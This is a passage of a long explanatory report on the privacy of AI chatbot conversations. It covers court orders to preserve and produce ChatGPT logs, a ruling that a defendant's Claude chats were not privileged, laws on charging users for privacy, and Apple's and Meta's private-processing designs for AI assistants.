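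District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Lost evidence is hard to replace, so a temporary order made some sense. But this one overrode the choices of hundreds of millions of people because of something a few of them might have done.

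### Which accounts it covered

Wang's written order does not distinguish between types of account. The source for the exemptions is OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), which says the court clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise. The table also shows which accounts' chats could be in a sample of 20 million that Wang later told OpenAI to hand over.

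| Account in 2025 | Did OpenAI have to keep deleted chats? | Could its chats be in the sample? |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Yes |
| Team (later renamed Business) | Yes | No |
| API without ZDR | Yes | No |
| Enterprise and Edu | No | No |
| API with ZDR | No, because OpenAI had stored nothing | No |

Under the preservation order, Pro subscribers had no more protection than free users. Paying for two seats on the small-business plan would not have exempted the self-employed translator either. Only businesses with Enterprise or zero data retention (ZDR) kept their privacy protections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) did not make this distinction when it said individuals lost protections "while business customers kept theirs".

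Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were exempt because there was no data to preserve, and Enterprise customers because the judge was willing to leave them out.

It's hard to see why Wang exempted Enterprise but not the ordinary API. OpenAI pointed out that API customers can't choose individual logs to delete, so they couldn't have been hiding evidence that way, but Wang still applied the order to them. Some of those customers ran health, finance or legal research services and relied on OpenAI's retention policy in dealing with their own customers. Willison thought the order put OpenAI at a serious disadvantage, because paying API customers might switch to a provider that could still keep its deletion promises.

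### What deletion was worth

If the man with the headaches had described his symptoms in a Temporary Chat in June 2025, the chat would have disappeared from his screen as usual, but OpenAI would have moved a copy into separate storage instead of erasing it within 30 days. No setting would have let him prevent this. Someone asked to join the lawsuit to object on users' behalf, but the court refused on procedural grounds.

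Deleting a chat still hid it from anyone who picked up his phone. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored copies, and only to meet legal obligations. The order didn't change his training setting. But he lost the assurance that the record would soon be deleted, and that assurance may have been why he chose Temporary Chat.

The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Under this agreement, it had to keep the man's June chat if he lived in Chicago but not if he lived in Lyon.

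In an update that October, OpenAI said the stored data covered April to September 2025. The data presumably starts in April because chats deleted that month were still waiting to be erased when Wang issued her order.

The agreement also made an exception for accounts associated with 89 internet domains listed by the newspapers, most of them belonging to news sites. OpenAI agreed to go on preserving logs from these accounts, wherever the users were. India's Deccan Herald is on the list. If a reporter there signed up for ChatGPT with her work email address, OpenAI may have had to keep chats she deleted after September, even though it could erase those of most other users.

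### The 20 million chats

The newspapers also wanted chats that OpenAI had kept in the normal way. They first asked for 1.4 billion, by OpenAI's account. Wang eventually ordered the company to produce 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes these as a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample leaves out temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

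Deleting a chat therefore protected users more before the preservation order than while it was in force. Someone who deleted a chat in 2023 kept it out of the sample, but a chat left in the user's history could be selected, and the user might have no way of finding out. OpenAI mentions no exception for people who had opted out of training.

OpenAI offered to search the sample of 20 million chats and hand over only those that might contain the newspapers' text. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) says the newspapers conceded that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of the sample might be relevant, which works out at 200 to 1,200 chats. The newspapers rejected the offer. They had some reason to, since a search for copied passages could miss close paraphrases, and they would also need ordinary chats to estimate how common copying was.

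A Times spokesperson said that no user's privacy was at risk, because the chats were anonymised and a protective order restricted who could see them. This claim was too confident, since what people write can identify them even after their names are removed.

On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld the order to produce the sample. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, he found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order were enough to protect users. He also distinguished the chats from secretly recorded phone calls, because users had "voluntarily disclosed" them to OpenAI.

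In March, Wang told OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted books and articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that she put off deciding whether to penalise OpenAI. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* that the company had only recently discovered these logs, and that the two sides had yet to discuss how to protect users' privacy in the handover.

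Throughout the lawsuit, OpenAI presented itself as the defender of its users. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that a company serious about privacy would not have gathered so much data. He has a point, since the newspapers could ask for tens of millions of conversations only because OpenAI still had them, although many people want their old chats saved.

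### Heppner's conversations with Claude

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. Although his lawyers had not suggested it, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, and he later shared the contents with them. Prosecutors accused him of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and he pleaded not guilty. When FBI agents searched his home that November, they seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

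Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege and work product protection. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit, chiefly so that lawyers can develop their strategy in private. On 10 February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled from the bench that neither applied.

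Rakoff (2026) set out his reasons a week later in *United States v. Heppner*. He calls Claude a "publicly available" platform and does not say which plan Heppner used. McDermott's *Lessons from United States v. Heppner* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls Claude a "consumer AI chatbot", which might lead readers to assume that a business account would have changed the ruling. Rakoff did not consider that question, so the last column below is an inference from his reasoning.

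| Why Heppner lost | Rakoff's reasoning | Would a commercial account help? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude isn't a lawyer | Privilege requires a communication between client and lawyer | No |
| The exchanges weren't confidential | Heppner shared them with an outside company whose policy allowed training and disclosure | Possibly, if the contract ruled these out |
| He wasn't seeking legal advice in the required sense | He used Claude on his own initiative, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice | No |
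| The documents weren't work product | His lawyers neither prepared nor requested them, and they didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time | No |

Rakoff wrote that the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough to defeat the claim of privilege. A better contract might have helped Heppner argue that his chats were confidential, but he would still have lost. Zero retention wouldn't have kept the documents from the FBI either, because the agents found them at his home.

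### How much the privacy policy mattered

Rakoff relied on Anthropic's terms in deciding that the chats weren't confidential. He cited the policy of 19 February 2025. As he described it, Anthropic collects prompts and replies, uses them to train Claude and may disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. It could make some disclosures in connection with disputes or litigation even without a subpoena.

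The judge's point about training is weaker than his point about disclosure. Under that policy, Anthropic did not train on ordinary consumer chats by default. He doesn't discuss this default in the opinion, or whether any of Heppner's chats fell under the exceptions to it. Someone who had kept training off could fairly argue that this part of the reasoning didn't describe their account, though the disclosure clause would still apply to them.

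Rakoff also drew on Stein's order about the ChatGPT logs. He took it to mean that users have no "substantial privacy interests" in conversations that they voluntarily disclose to an AI platform and that the platform "retains in the normal course of its business". A customer with ZDR could try to distinguish its case because the provider doesn't normally retain the conversation. The customer would still have to show that it met the other requirements for privilege.

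Rakoff left open whether privilege could cover a client's use of AI at a lawyer's direction. Had a lawyer told the client to use Claude, he wrote, it might arguably have worked like a "highly trained professional" acting as the lawyer's agent, and privilege can cover communications with such an agent. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* calls this passage the court's invitation. An employee who consulted a company chatbot on her own initiative couldn't count on this reasoning, because it depends on the lawyer's involvement.

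Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), another law firm's analysis, rejects the claim that using AI for legal matters automatically waives privilege. It says Rakoff applied traditional principles that don't depend on the technology. That seems right about the result, but one footnote has wider implications. In it, Rakoff says that by typing anything his lawyers had told him into Claude, Heppner gave up privilege over it, just as if he had told any other third party. People routinely send their lawyers' advice through email and cloud storage run by outside companies, and the opinion doesn't fully explain why Claude should be different.

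### A ruling the other way

Rakoff believed he was the first judge in the country to decide the question. But on the day of his bench ruling, another court reached the opposite conclusion in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, according to *United States v Heppner*, a reference page on AI Law Wiki.

Much of the disagreement about Heppner is over whether typing into an AI assistant is more like making private notes with a tool, such as a word processor, or telling a third party. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* takes the second view and defends Rakoff. He had considered the word processor comparison himself and replied that using one doesn't make a document privileged either. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether using one destroys an existing privilege.

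Other trial judges don't have to follow *Heppner*. Rakoff himself declined to follow *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 decision from his own district. *Shih* protected material a woman had prepared for litigation and didn't require proof that a lawyer had directed the work. A company's lawyers can cite *Heppner* as evidence that privacy terms matter, but not that a business plan preserves privilege.

### Should conversations with AI have their own privilege?

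One response to these cases would be a new legal privilege for conversations with AI, like the one for conversations with lawyers. It could protect people on any plan, because the protection would come from the law rather than from a contract with the provider.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's ruling flawed and say it threatens the access to legal services that AI tools can provide. In their example, a defendant who uses an AI translator could lose attorney-client privilege. It would be perverse if a client couldn't speak freely with her lawyer because she needed a machine to translate.

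Rakoff quotes the main objection to an AI privilege from Ira P. Robbins's essay *Against an AI Privilege* (2025). Robbins argues that recognised privileges depend on a trusting human relationship, such as the one with a lawyer, who owes duties to the client and can face professional discipline. An AI assistant has no professional licence to lose, so this is a good argument against treating Claude as a lawyer, but it is a weaker one against protecting a client who uses Claude to communicate with a lawyer.

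A broad privilege would also keep evidence from people with legitimate claims, which is why courts interpret existing privileges narrowly. If every ChatGPT conversation were privileged, the newspapers might have been unable to examine how OpenAI's product used their work, and OpenAI would have benefited from a rule meant for its users. A privilege also might not stop a provider from training on chats or using them to choose advertisements, since it would mainly limit what courts and investigators could obtain.

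A narrower rule could protect AI used to translate, organise or prepare communications with a lawyer, even if the lawyer hadn't suggested using it. This would address Curl and Kshirsagar's example without hiding most chats from courts. But it wouldn't help people who use a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer.

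## Laws on charging people for privacy

Before ChatGPT existed, regulators were already arguing about whether companies may charge for privacy. The disputes concerned broadband, shops and social networks, and the resulting rules differ considerably. Some of these rules apply to AI assistants, though lawmakers didn't write them with assistants in mind.

### AT&T's $29 a month

AT&T launched GigaPower, a fibre internet service, in Austin, Texas, in 2013. Customers could get its best price only if they joined Internet Preferences, which tracked their browsing so that AT&T could sell targeted advertising. In Kansas City, AT&T charged $70 a month with tracking and $99 without, according to MediaPost, so avoiding tracking cost an extra $348 a year.

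Fox Business' *AT&T Drops Its Controversial Extra Charge for Privacy* puts the extra charge at $29 for internet access alone, but customers who also bought television or phone service could pay more. MediaPost put the highest cost of avoiding tracking at $66 a month, including fees and taxes, or $792 a year.

FierceTelecom's *AT&T stops tracking internet activity of GigaPower customers* calls the $29 a discount for people who accepted tracking, while critics called it a charge for privacy. The bill is the same either way, but the wording affects what customers notice. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, complained that AT&T advertised only the lower price and mentioned an "ongoing discount" without explaining it. Customers had to click through two links to learn about the tracking. AT&T said few people declined it, possibly because most didn't mind being tracked or were unaware of it.

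AT&T dropped the programme on 30 September 2016, saying it wanted to simplify its offers (Pressman, 2016, *Here's Why AT&T Internet Customers Won't Pay Extra for Privacy Anymore*). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, was then preparing privacy rules for broadband. It adopted them four weeks later by three votes to two.

The FCC treated refusing service differently from offering a discount. It barred broadband providers from turning away or cutting off customers who wouldn't give up their privacy rights. In its order (Federal Register, 2016), the FCC reasoned that people with no other choice haven't really given their approval, and that lower-income customers would suffer most.

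Providers could still offer lower prices in return for data, on these conditions:

- They had to explain clearly what they would collect, how they would use it and who would receive it, both when they made the offer and when a customer accepted it.
- They had to advertise the equivalent plan without data sharing at least as prominently.
- Customers had to opt in, and had to be able to change their minds easily at any time.

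AT&T could therefore have kept its $29 difference under these rules, but would have had to advertise it differently. The FCC set no maximum on what providers could charge for privacy, though 38 public interest groups had told it that privacy could cost customers up to $800 a year. It reserved the right to step in if a provider inflated its prices until customers had little real choice.

The conditions on discounts never took effect. The FCC had given providers at least a year from publication in December 2016 to comply, and Congress repealed the rules before that period ended, in a resolution President Trump signed on 3 April 2017. The law Congress used also stops an agency from issuing substantially the same rule again unless Congress authorises it. Bob Quinn, a senior vice president at AT&T, later said on C-SPAN that the company might bring the privacy charge back, according to the International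 Business Times.

Even without the repeal, the rules would not have helped ChatGPT users. They did not apply to websites and other "edge services", which the FCC left to the Federal Trade Commission (FCC, 2016).

### California's test: what is the data worth?

California's privacy law covers AI companies. According to King and colleagues, all six developers they studied must comply with it when they serve people in the state.

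The California Civil Code's *Consumers' Right of No Retaliation Following Opt Out* (2023) bars businesses from penalising people for using their rights under the privacy law. A business can't refuse to serve them, charge them more or give them a worse service, or suggest that it will. But it may vary price or quality if the difference is "reasonably related to the value provided to the business by the consumer's data".

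The test depends on what the data is worth to the company. The man with the headaches might pay $50 to keep his symptoms out of a training run, while the company might gain only a few cents from using them. If the test applies, the company can't base its price on how worried he is.

California's regulations include an example about a bookseller, which Prighter's *Discriminatory Practices* reproduces. A customer who receives discount coupons asks the shop to delete her data. The shop deletes it and stops sending the coupons. That counts as discrimination unless the value of the coupons is reasonably related to the value of her data.

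Suppose an AI assistant costs $20 a month, or $25 if the customer doesn't want the company to train on her chats. If the test applies, the company has to make a good-faith estimate of what her data is worth and show that the extra $5 is reasonably related to it, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's account of the regulations.

The company might reason that its 10 million subscribers' chats improve its models enough to bring in an extra $60 million a year. That is $6 per subscriber a year, or 50 cents a month, so the $5 monthly charge would be ten times too high. The chats would have to bring in $600 million a year to justify it. The company could instead estimate what it would lose if one subscriber refused to share their chats, but that would probably be close to nothing.

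Google's reported half-price tier for developers who share their data offers a rough comparison. In the earlier example of a student summarising articles, sharing data saved her about a quarter of a cent per request. At that rate, a person who sent 300 similar requests a month would supply data worth about 79 cents, and would need to send roughly 1,900 to reach $5. The discount is an imprecise measure of the data's value, since Google may also be using it to attract customers, but it suggests that $5 would be hard to defend for an ordinary user.

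The company may never have to do this calculation, however. King and colleagues list six rights under the Californian law:

- to know what information a company has collected
- to delete it
- to correct it
- to opt out of its sale or sharing
- to limit the use of sensitive information
- to receive equal treatment when using these rights.

There is no general right to stop a company from training its own models on what a customer types. If a customer isn't exercising a legal right by refusing training, charging her more doesn't penalise her for exercising one. The law firm BCLP argues similarly that loyalty schemes need to pass the value test only if the business discriminates against someone for using a privacy right. On that reading, the company could charge either $5 or $50 more for the assistant without training.

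The right to limit the use of sensitive information might help the man with the headaches, because health information counts as sensitive. But California exempts sensitive information that a business doesn't use to infer characteristics about a person. A company could argue that it uses his chats to train a general model to answer questions better, not to learn anything about him. His rights would be clearer if the company sold his chats to a data broker. He could then opt out of the sale, and a $5 charge for opting out would have to pass the value test.

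Another part of the same section covers payments and discounts that a business offers for collecting, selling, sharing or retaining personal information. The offer must not be coercive, and the customer has to opt in first and can withdraw at any time. If she refuses, the business normally has to wait 12 months before asking again. If the $20 price were a discount for letting the company keep her chats for five years, it could well fall under this rule. The company would then need her agreement in advance, and a setting that was on by default would not be enough.

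The law also leaves businesses free to sell premium features. OpenAI can charge for a better model or more messages without working out what anyone's data is worth. If a company puts better privacy and better features in the same plan, the charge for privacy is harder to separate from the charge for features, because the company can attribute the whole price difference to the features.

Meta gives American users of Meta AI no way to refuse training, and this section of California's law doesn't require it to offer one. Oddly, a competitor that let users refuse for $5 would face questions about the value of their data that Meta avoids by offering no choice.

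### Meta's subscription in Europe

In November 2023 Meta began asking Facebook and Instagram users in the EU either to let it combine their personal data for personalised advertising or to pay a monthly subscription to see no ads. This arrangement is known as pay-or-consent.

Meta's defence relies on a July 2023 judgment in a case between the company and Germany's competition authority. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that people must be free to refuse data use that a service doesn't need and still use the service. The company should offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

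The court did not explain what would make a fee necessary or appropriate. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, tried to explain this in its *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024). It noted that the wording of the French and German versions of the judgment is closer to "where appropriate" than "if necessary". It concluded that the court had not banned these fees in principle, but that a company should ask whether it should charge at all before deciding how much.

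The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) thought that in most cases a large platform can't obtain valid consent if it offers people only a choice between personalised advertising and a fee. It said the platform should consider adding a free version whose advertisements use little or no personal data, and that any fee must be low enough that people don't feel forced to consent. The EDPB warned against turning data protection into "a premium feature reserved for the wealthy or the well-off".

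It gave no formula or maximum price. A platform has to document why it considers its fee appropriate, and regulators can intervene if they find that people's consent wasn't freely given. This differs from California's approach because a fee could match the value of the data and still be too high for people to have a real choice.

The European Commission acted against Meta under another law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies to a few very large platforms known as gatekeepers. Gatekeepers need consent to combine people's data across services, and must offer a less personalised but equivalent version to anyone who refuses. On 23 April 2025 the Commission found that Meta's two options did not include such a version and did not let people consent freely. It fined the company €200 million.

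Meta breached the EU's Digital Markets Act from March to November 2024 and had 60 days to comply, according to *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA* (Munch, 2025). Meta had by then introduced a free option with less personalised ads. Barczentewicz notes in *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business?* that the Commission still thought the breach might be continuing.

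Meta appealed. In *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA*, Lamb (2025), one of the company's senior lawyers, calls the decision unlawful and accuses the Commission of ignoring the 2023 judgment. He is right that the court had accepted the idea of a fee, but it ruled before the DMA's requirements came into force, and its remark about a fee doesn't remove the separate duty to offer a less personalised version. Barczentewicz objects instead that the Commission was willing to disregard the economic harm its enforcement does to gatekeepers. A platform that earns less from each free user may have to save money elsewhere, but people's right to refuse would mean little if it depended on protecting the platform's revenue.

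In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced that Meta would let EU users choose, from January 2026, between sharing all their data and seeing fully personalised advertising, or sharing less and seeing less personalised advertising. Two months after the launch, Meta (2026) claimed in its compliance report that it had been "fully compliant" since March 2024, which includes the months for which the Commission had fined it.

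BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, disagreed, arguing that Meta still collected too much data for people to consent properly and that the wording and design of the screens pushed them towards full personalisation. It asked the Commission to impose periodic penalty payments where appropriate. BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, said that Meta kept making small adjustments instead of solving the problem, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *Organização dos Consumidores da UE alerta que modelo da Meta viola normas*.

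The European Commission had not endorsed the new model by May 2026. It still planned to collect evidence on how the model worked and how many people chose each option, according to its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on Meta's appeal by late 2026.

According to the same report, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had introduced consent screens of their own, and a significant percentage of users refused to let the companies combine their data across services. A company that expects users to respond the same way to a question about AI training has a strong reason not to ask.

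### Legitimate interest and the right to object

The EDPB's opinion concerns companies that need consent for personalised advertising. AI companies can try to avoid needing consent by relying on legitimate interest, as Anthropic does for training. King and colleagues mention legitimate interest, consent and contract as the usual grounds in European law for using personal data scraped from the web.

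To rely on legitimate interest, a company must have a lawful aim and need the data to achieve it, and people's interests and rights must not outweigh that aim. Improving a model is probably a lawful aim, but the other two requirements are harder to meet. Anthropic built successful models for years without training on ordinary consumer chats by default, so it is harder to argue that it needs them now. It could answer that its competitors use such data and that newer models need more of it.

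A regulator weighing people's interests against the company's would consider what users reasonably expect. It helps an AI company's case that it can tell its users about training and give them a switch to control it, which it can't easily do for strangers whose posts it has scraped. But people tell a chatbot things they would never post in public, like the man with the headaches, who told it something he hadn't even told his wife.

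The GDPR gives extra protection to health data, such as symptoms a user describes to an assistant. Legitimate interest isn't enough by itself to justify using this data. The company generally needs explicit consent or one of the law's specific exceptions, but it may not know which chats contain health data.

When a company relies on legitimate interest to use people's data, they have a right to object for reasons connected with their situation. The company then has to stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. If it uses the data for direct marketing, it has to stop whatever their reason for objecting. The switches that OpenAI and Anthropic offer are more generous in one respect, because users don't have to give a reason.

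A company also can't normally charge people for exercising this right. If a company offering an assistant in France trained on chats under legitimate interest and charged users €5 a month to stop, it would be charging for an objection that the GDPR requires it to handle for free. It could switch to consent as its legal basis, but users would then have to opt in, and the company would have to explain how their choice was free if refusing carried a fee.

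The right to object only helps people who know about it. The man's wife and mother-in-law could object to the use of the information he typed about them, but they have no account with the company and probably don't know that it has the information.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems, subject to safeguards. The proposal would also give people an unconditional right to object, without needing a reason related to their situation. Companies would have more certainty about training by default but would find it harder to refuse an opt-out. The change does not appear to have become law by late 2026, so companies still have to justify training under the existing test.

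### What AI companies can charge for

The table applies each set of rules to ways of selling an AI assistant. The column for the American broadband rules is hypothetical because Congress repealed them and they never covered assistants.

| Practice | 2016 US broadband rules | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service without training | Forbidden | Apparently permitted, unless it penalises someone for using another privacy right | Consent would probably be invalid; under legitimate interest, people can object |
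| A lower price for people who opt in to training | Permitted with clear notice | Permitted if the discount fits the data's value | Open, but people need a real choice |
| Training by default, with a fee to stop it | Forbidden, because any price difference tied to data use required opt-in | Open | Forbidden in practice, because objecting is free and consent requires an opt-in |
| Training by default, with a free opt-out | Forbidden for sensitive data | Permitted | Permitted if legitimate interest applies |
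| No training by default for business customers only | Not directly addressed | Not directly addressed | Permitted if the consumer default is lawful |

Most AI companies do what the last two rows describe. They don't charge individuals to refuse training, so rules about unfair fees have little effect on them. European regulators could still challenge training by default by deciding that a company's interest in training doesn't outweigh its users' rights.

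Google's Keep Activity setting is a less clear-cut case than a free switch, because users who refuse training in the Gemini app also lose their saved history. The EDPB would not normally regard a version with fewer features as equivalent, unless the missing features required the data use the person had refused. Google can store a conversation for the user without training on it, as it does for Workspace customers. However, the EDPB's opinion is about advertising on large platforms, so a regulator would have to extend the reasoning to training.

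The EDPB also thought that people should be able to accept one use of their data and refuse another, so a company could not ask for a single consent to advertising, personalisation and service improvement. A company also could not defend itself by pointing to a competitor with better terms, because the EDPB expects each company to offer the alternative itself.

OpenAI's advertising in ChatGPT is closer to what the EDPB recommended. Where OpenAI asks people to opt in to personalisation, those who refuse can keep using the normal free version with less personalised ads, which is much like the EDPB's free third option. If the only free alternative to personalised advertising were the ad-free version with lower limits, the loss of features would be a problem under the EDPB's reasoning.

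The DMA covers fewer assistants. The Commission's annual report lists seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them. The law applies to particular services that a gatekeeper runs, such as a social network or a search engine, so Alphabet's status doesn't automatically bring every Gemini conversation under the DMA.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) could matter when a gatekeeper combines an assistant's data with data from one of its core platform services. If Meta wanted to use EU users' chats with Meta AI to choose advertisements on Facebook, it would probably need to get their consent and offer a less personalised alternative. This may be one reason Meta left the EU out when it introduced that practice in December 2025, although it also left out the UK, where the DMA doesn't apply.

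The FCC went furthest in restricting what companies could ask of individuals, but it accepted that large business customers might have different terms. It exempted business phone services from its detailed privacy rules if the contract dealt with privacy, because such customers had the knowledge and bargaining power to protect themselves. The exemption did not cover ordinary broadband, which businesses usually buy on standard terms. The rules therefore protected customers who couldn't negotiate, whereas AI companies mostly leave such customers to find a privacy setting themselves.

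## Assistants that give every user the stronger protection

Apple, Meta and the Swiss company Proton offer ordinary users an assistant, or a mode within one, with stronger privacy protection than ChatGPT Plus or Claude Max provides by default. Users don't have to find a privacy setting to get it. People can also run a model on their own computer and send nothing to a provider.

Proton's users mostly have to trust the company's promise, while Apple and Meta have also built servers meant to stop their own staff from breaking theirs.

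### How Apple answers a question without keeping it

A model has to read a question in order to answer it, so the server needs an unencrypted copy, at least briefly. Apple's answer to this problem is Private Cloud Compute, which it launched in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Suppose the man with the headaches describes his symptoms to Siri AI, the assistant Apple announced in June 2026, and his iPhone needs a larger model. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes roughly these steps:

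1. The phone asks for available servers. Apple's system offers a small group without knowing who is asking, so it can't steer one person's questions to a server that someone has tampered with.
2. Each server provides cryptographic proof of the software it is running. The phone compares this with a public log of approved versions and rejects any server that doesn't match.
3. The phone encrypts the question so that only the servers that passed the check can open it. It sends the question through another company's relay, which hides the man's internet address from Apple.
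4. A server decrypts the question, runs the model and returns the answer. Apple left out the remote login and general logging tools that administrators normally use, so its staff have no ordinary way to look inside.
5. The server deletes the data. Each time it restarts, it also discards the keys to its storage, which makes anything left there unreadable.

With Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the phone sends a question only after it checks what software the server is running. Apple publishes that software for outsiders to examine, whereas most providers ask users to trust that a server doesn't log their chats. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the research tools Apple offers outsiders and the rewards it pays them for finding flaws.

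The protection still depends on someone finding flaws in the software. Apple records each version in the log before phones will send it questions, but gives itself up to 90 days to publish the software. A faulty version could therefore handle questions for weeks before outside researchers saw it, although Apple couldn't remove it from the log unnoticed.

In an early review, *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits judged Apple's design far better than many others. The firm also noted that Apple's claim to keep no data can hold only if the servers just answer questions, because training would require keeping data. Answering questions was the only use Apple had described.

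A record of a conversation can still exist after it is deleted from the server. According to TechSpot's *Apple iOS 27 brings long-awaited Siri AI overhaul, with daily usage limits*, Siri AI encrypts conversations and stores them in the user's iCloud account so people can continue them on another device. The man could show his specialist what he wrote three weeks earlier, which he couldn't do in Gemini with Keep Activity off. But anyone who can unlock his phone might read it too.

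### Apple's use of Google's cloud

At first Apple ran Private Cloud Compute only in its own data centres, on its own chips. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and using other software tools, would run in Google's cloud on NVIDIA chips. Apple built the models with technology from Google's Gemini. Stan (2026) reported in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that the new Siri runs on a custom Gemini model.

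Apple says the same requirements apply to the Google hardware it uses, and that its devices will trust only software Apple has approved. It keeps a tamper-evident record of that hardware. It requires proof from at least two independent manufacturers for the parts that could leak data if compromised, so a fault at one manufacturer shouldn't be enough to expose a user's question.

Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during the summer preview, so people who tried the new features early did so before all the protections were in place. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reported that by July Apple was notifying users when a feature used Google's servers.

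### What Apple charges for

Apple charges for extra use of its assistant but not for extra privacy. In June it said that most plans of iCloud+, its paid storage subscription, would include higher daily limits on features that need large server models, according to MacRumors' *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27* (2026). According to Apple's support page, people who reach a limit will have to wait before using that feature again, and more access will be available for a fee. The privacy promise in Apple's launch announcement (2026) does not distinguish between free and paying users.

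The limits can still affect privacy indirectly. If the man runs out of requests halfway through describing his symptoms, he may finish the conversation in ChatGPT, where OpenAI can train on it by default. He also needs a supported Apple device, which is the main cost for anyone who doesn't already own one.

Location also matters, but this time Europeans are worse off. Apple (2026) announced that people in the EU wouldn't get Siri AI on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches with the 2027 software, but could use it on Macs and Apple's headset.

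### WhatsApp's Incognito Chat

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. But if Meta's ordinary servers summarised those messages, the company would be able to read them too. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) presented an optional system for using AI on messages without giving Meta access to them.

Private Processing resembles Apple's system, but Meta built it on commercial processors from AMD and NVIDIA. It relies on confidential computing, in which the processor isolates each program from the rest of the machine. Before sending a message, the user's phone checks the program's identity against a log signed by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company.

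In May 2026 Meta extended this protection from summaries and writing suggestions to whole conversations with its assistant. *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app and mentioned no charge or subscription. Meta says it can't read these conversations and doesn't save them.

Users give up some features for this protection. Good Morning America reported that they can't upload or create images, so the man couldn't photograph his hospital letter and ask what it meant. Quartz (2026) reported that closing the app or locking the phone ends the session, and the assistant remembers nothing afterwards. If his phone locked while he was looking for his tablets, he would have to explain everything again.

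Web searches also weaken the claim that Meta can't see anything. According to Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026), the assistant may write a search query when it needs current information. The query leaves the protected environment unencrypted and goes through Meta's ordinary systems to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters, allows up to five per message and doesn't attach the user's identity.

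A search query of a hundred characters can reveal a lot. "Headaches nausea three weeks low-cost neurologist Peoria" takes fewer than 60, and a similar query from a small town might come close to identifying someone. Users can see each query and can turn web search off, but without it the assistant can't look up opening hours or recent medical advice.

### What outside reviewers checked

Meta has had more than one outside firm examine Private Processing. Trail of Bits reviewed it with full access to the source code and working servers (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025). The firm considered the difficult case of a Meta insider with physical access to the machines, and later spent five working days checking Meta's fixes.

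NCC Group (2025), another security firm, examined the message summary service, mainly by reading its code. The firm calls its work a "best effort, time-boxed review" and says no such review could be exhaustive.

Both checks were serious, but they covered message summaries and came before Incognito Chat. A conversation that can trigger web searches gives information more ways to leave the protected environment than a summary does. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) still listed open verification questions.

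Meta's paper describes several weaknesses in the hardware. The NVIDIA chips in Meta's system don't encrypt their own memory, or the connections between chips when a model needs more than one. AMD's protection doesn't cover some ways that information can leak, so Meta has to deal with those in software. The design also assumes that the hardware makers don't help an attacker. For the man with the headaches, these weaknesses matter less than an employee being able to open his chats from an office computer, but they make "completely private" too strong a description.

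WhatsApp users can also record what their phone sent to Private Processing and export a report with the technical proof. Few people would know how to check that proof, but the reports could still protect people who never open one, because Meta can't know which users will pass theirs to a researcher.

### Why the protection stops at one mode

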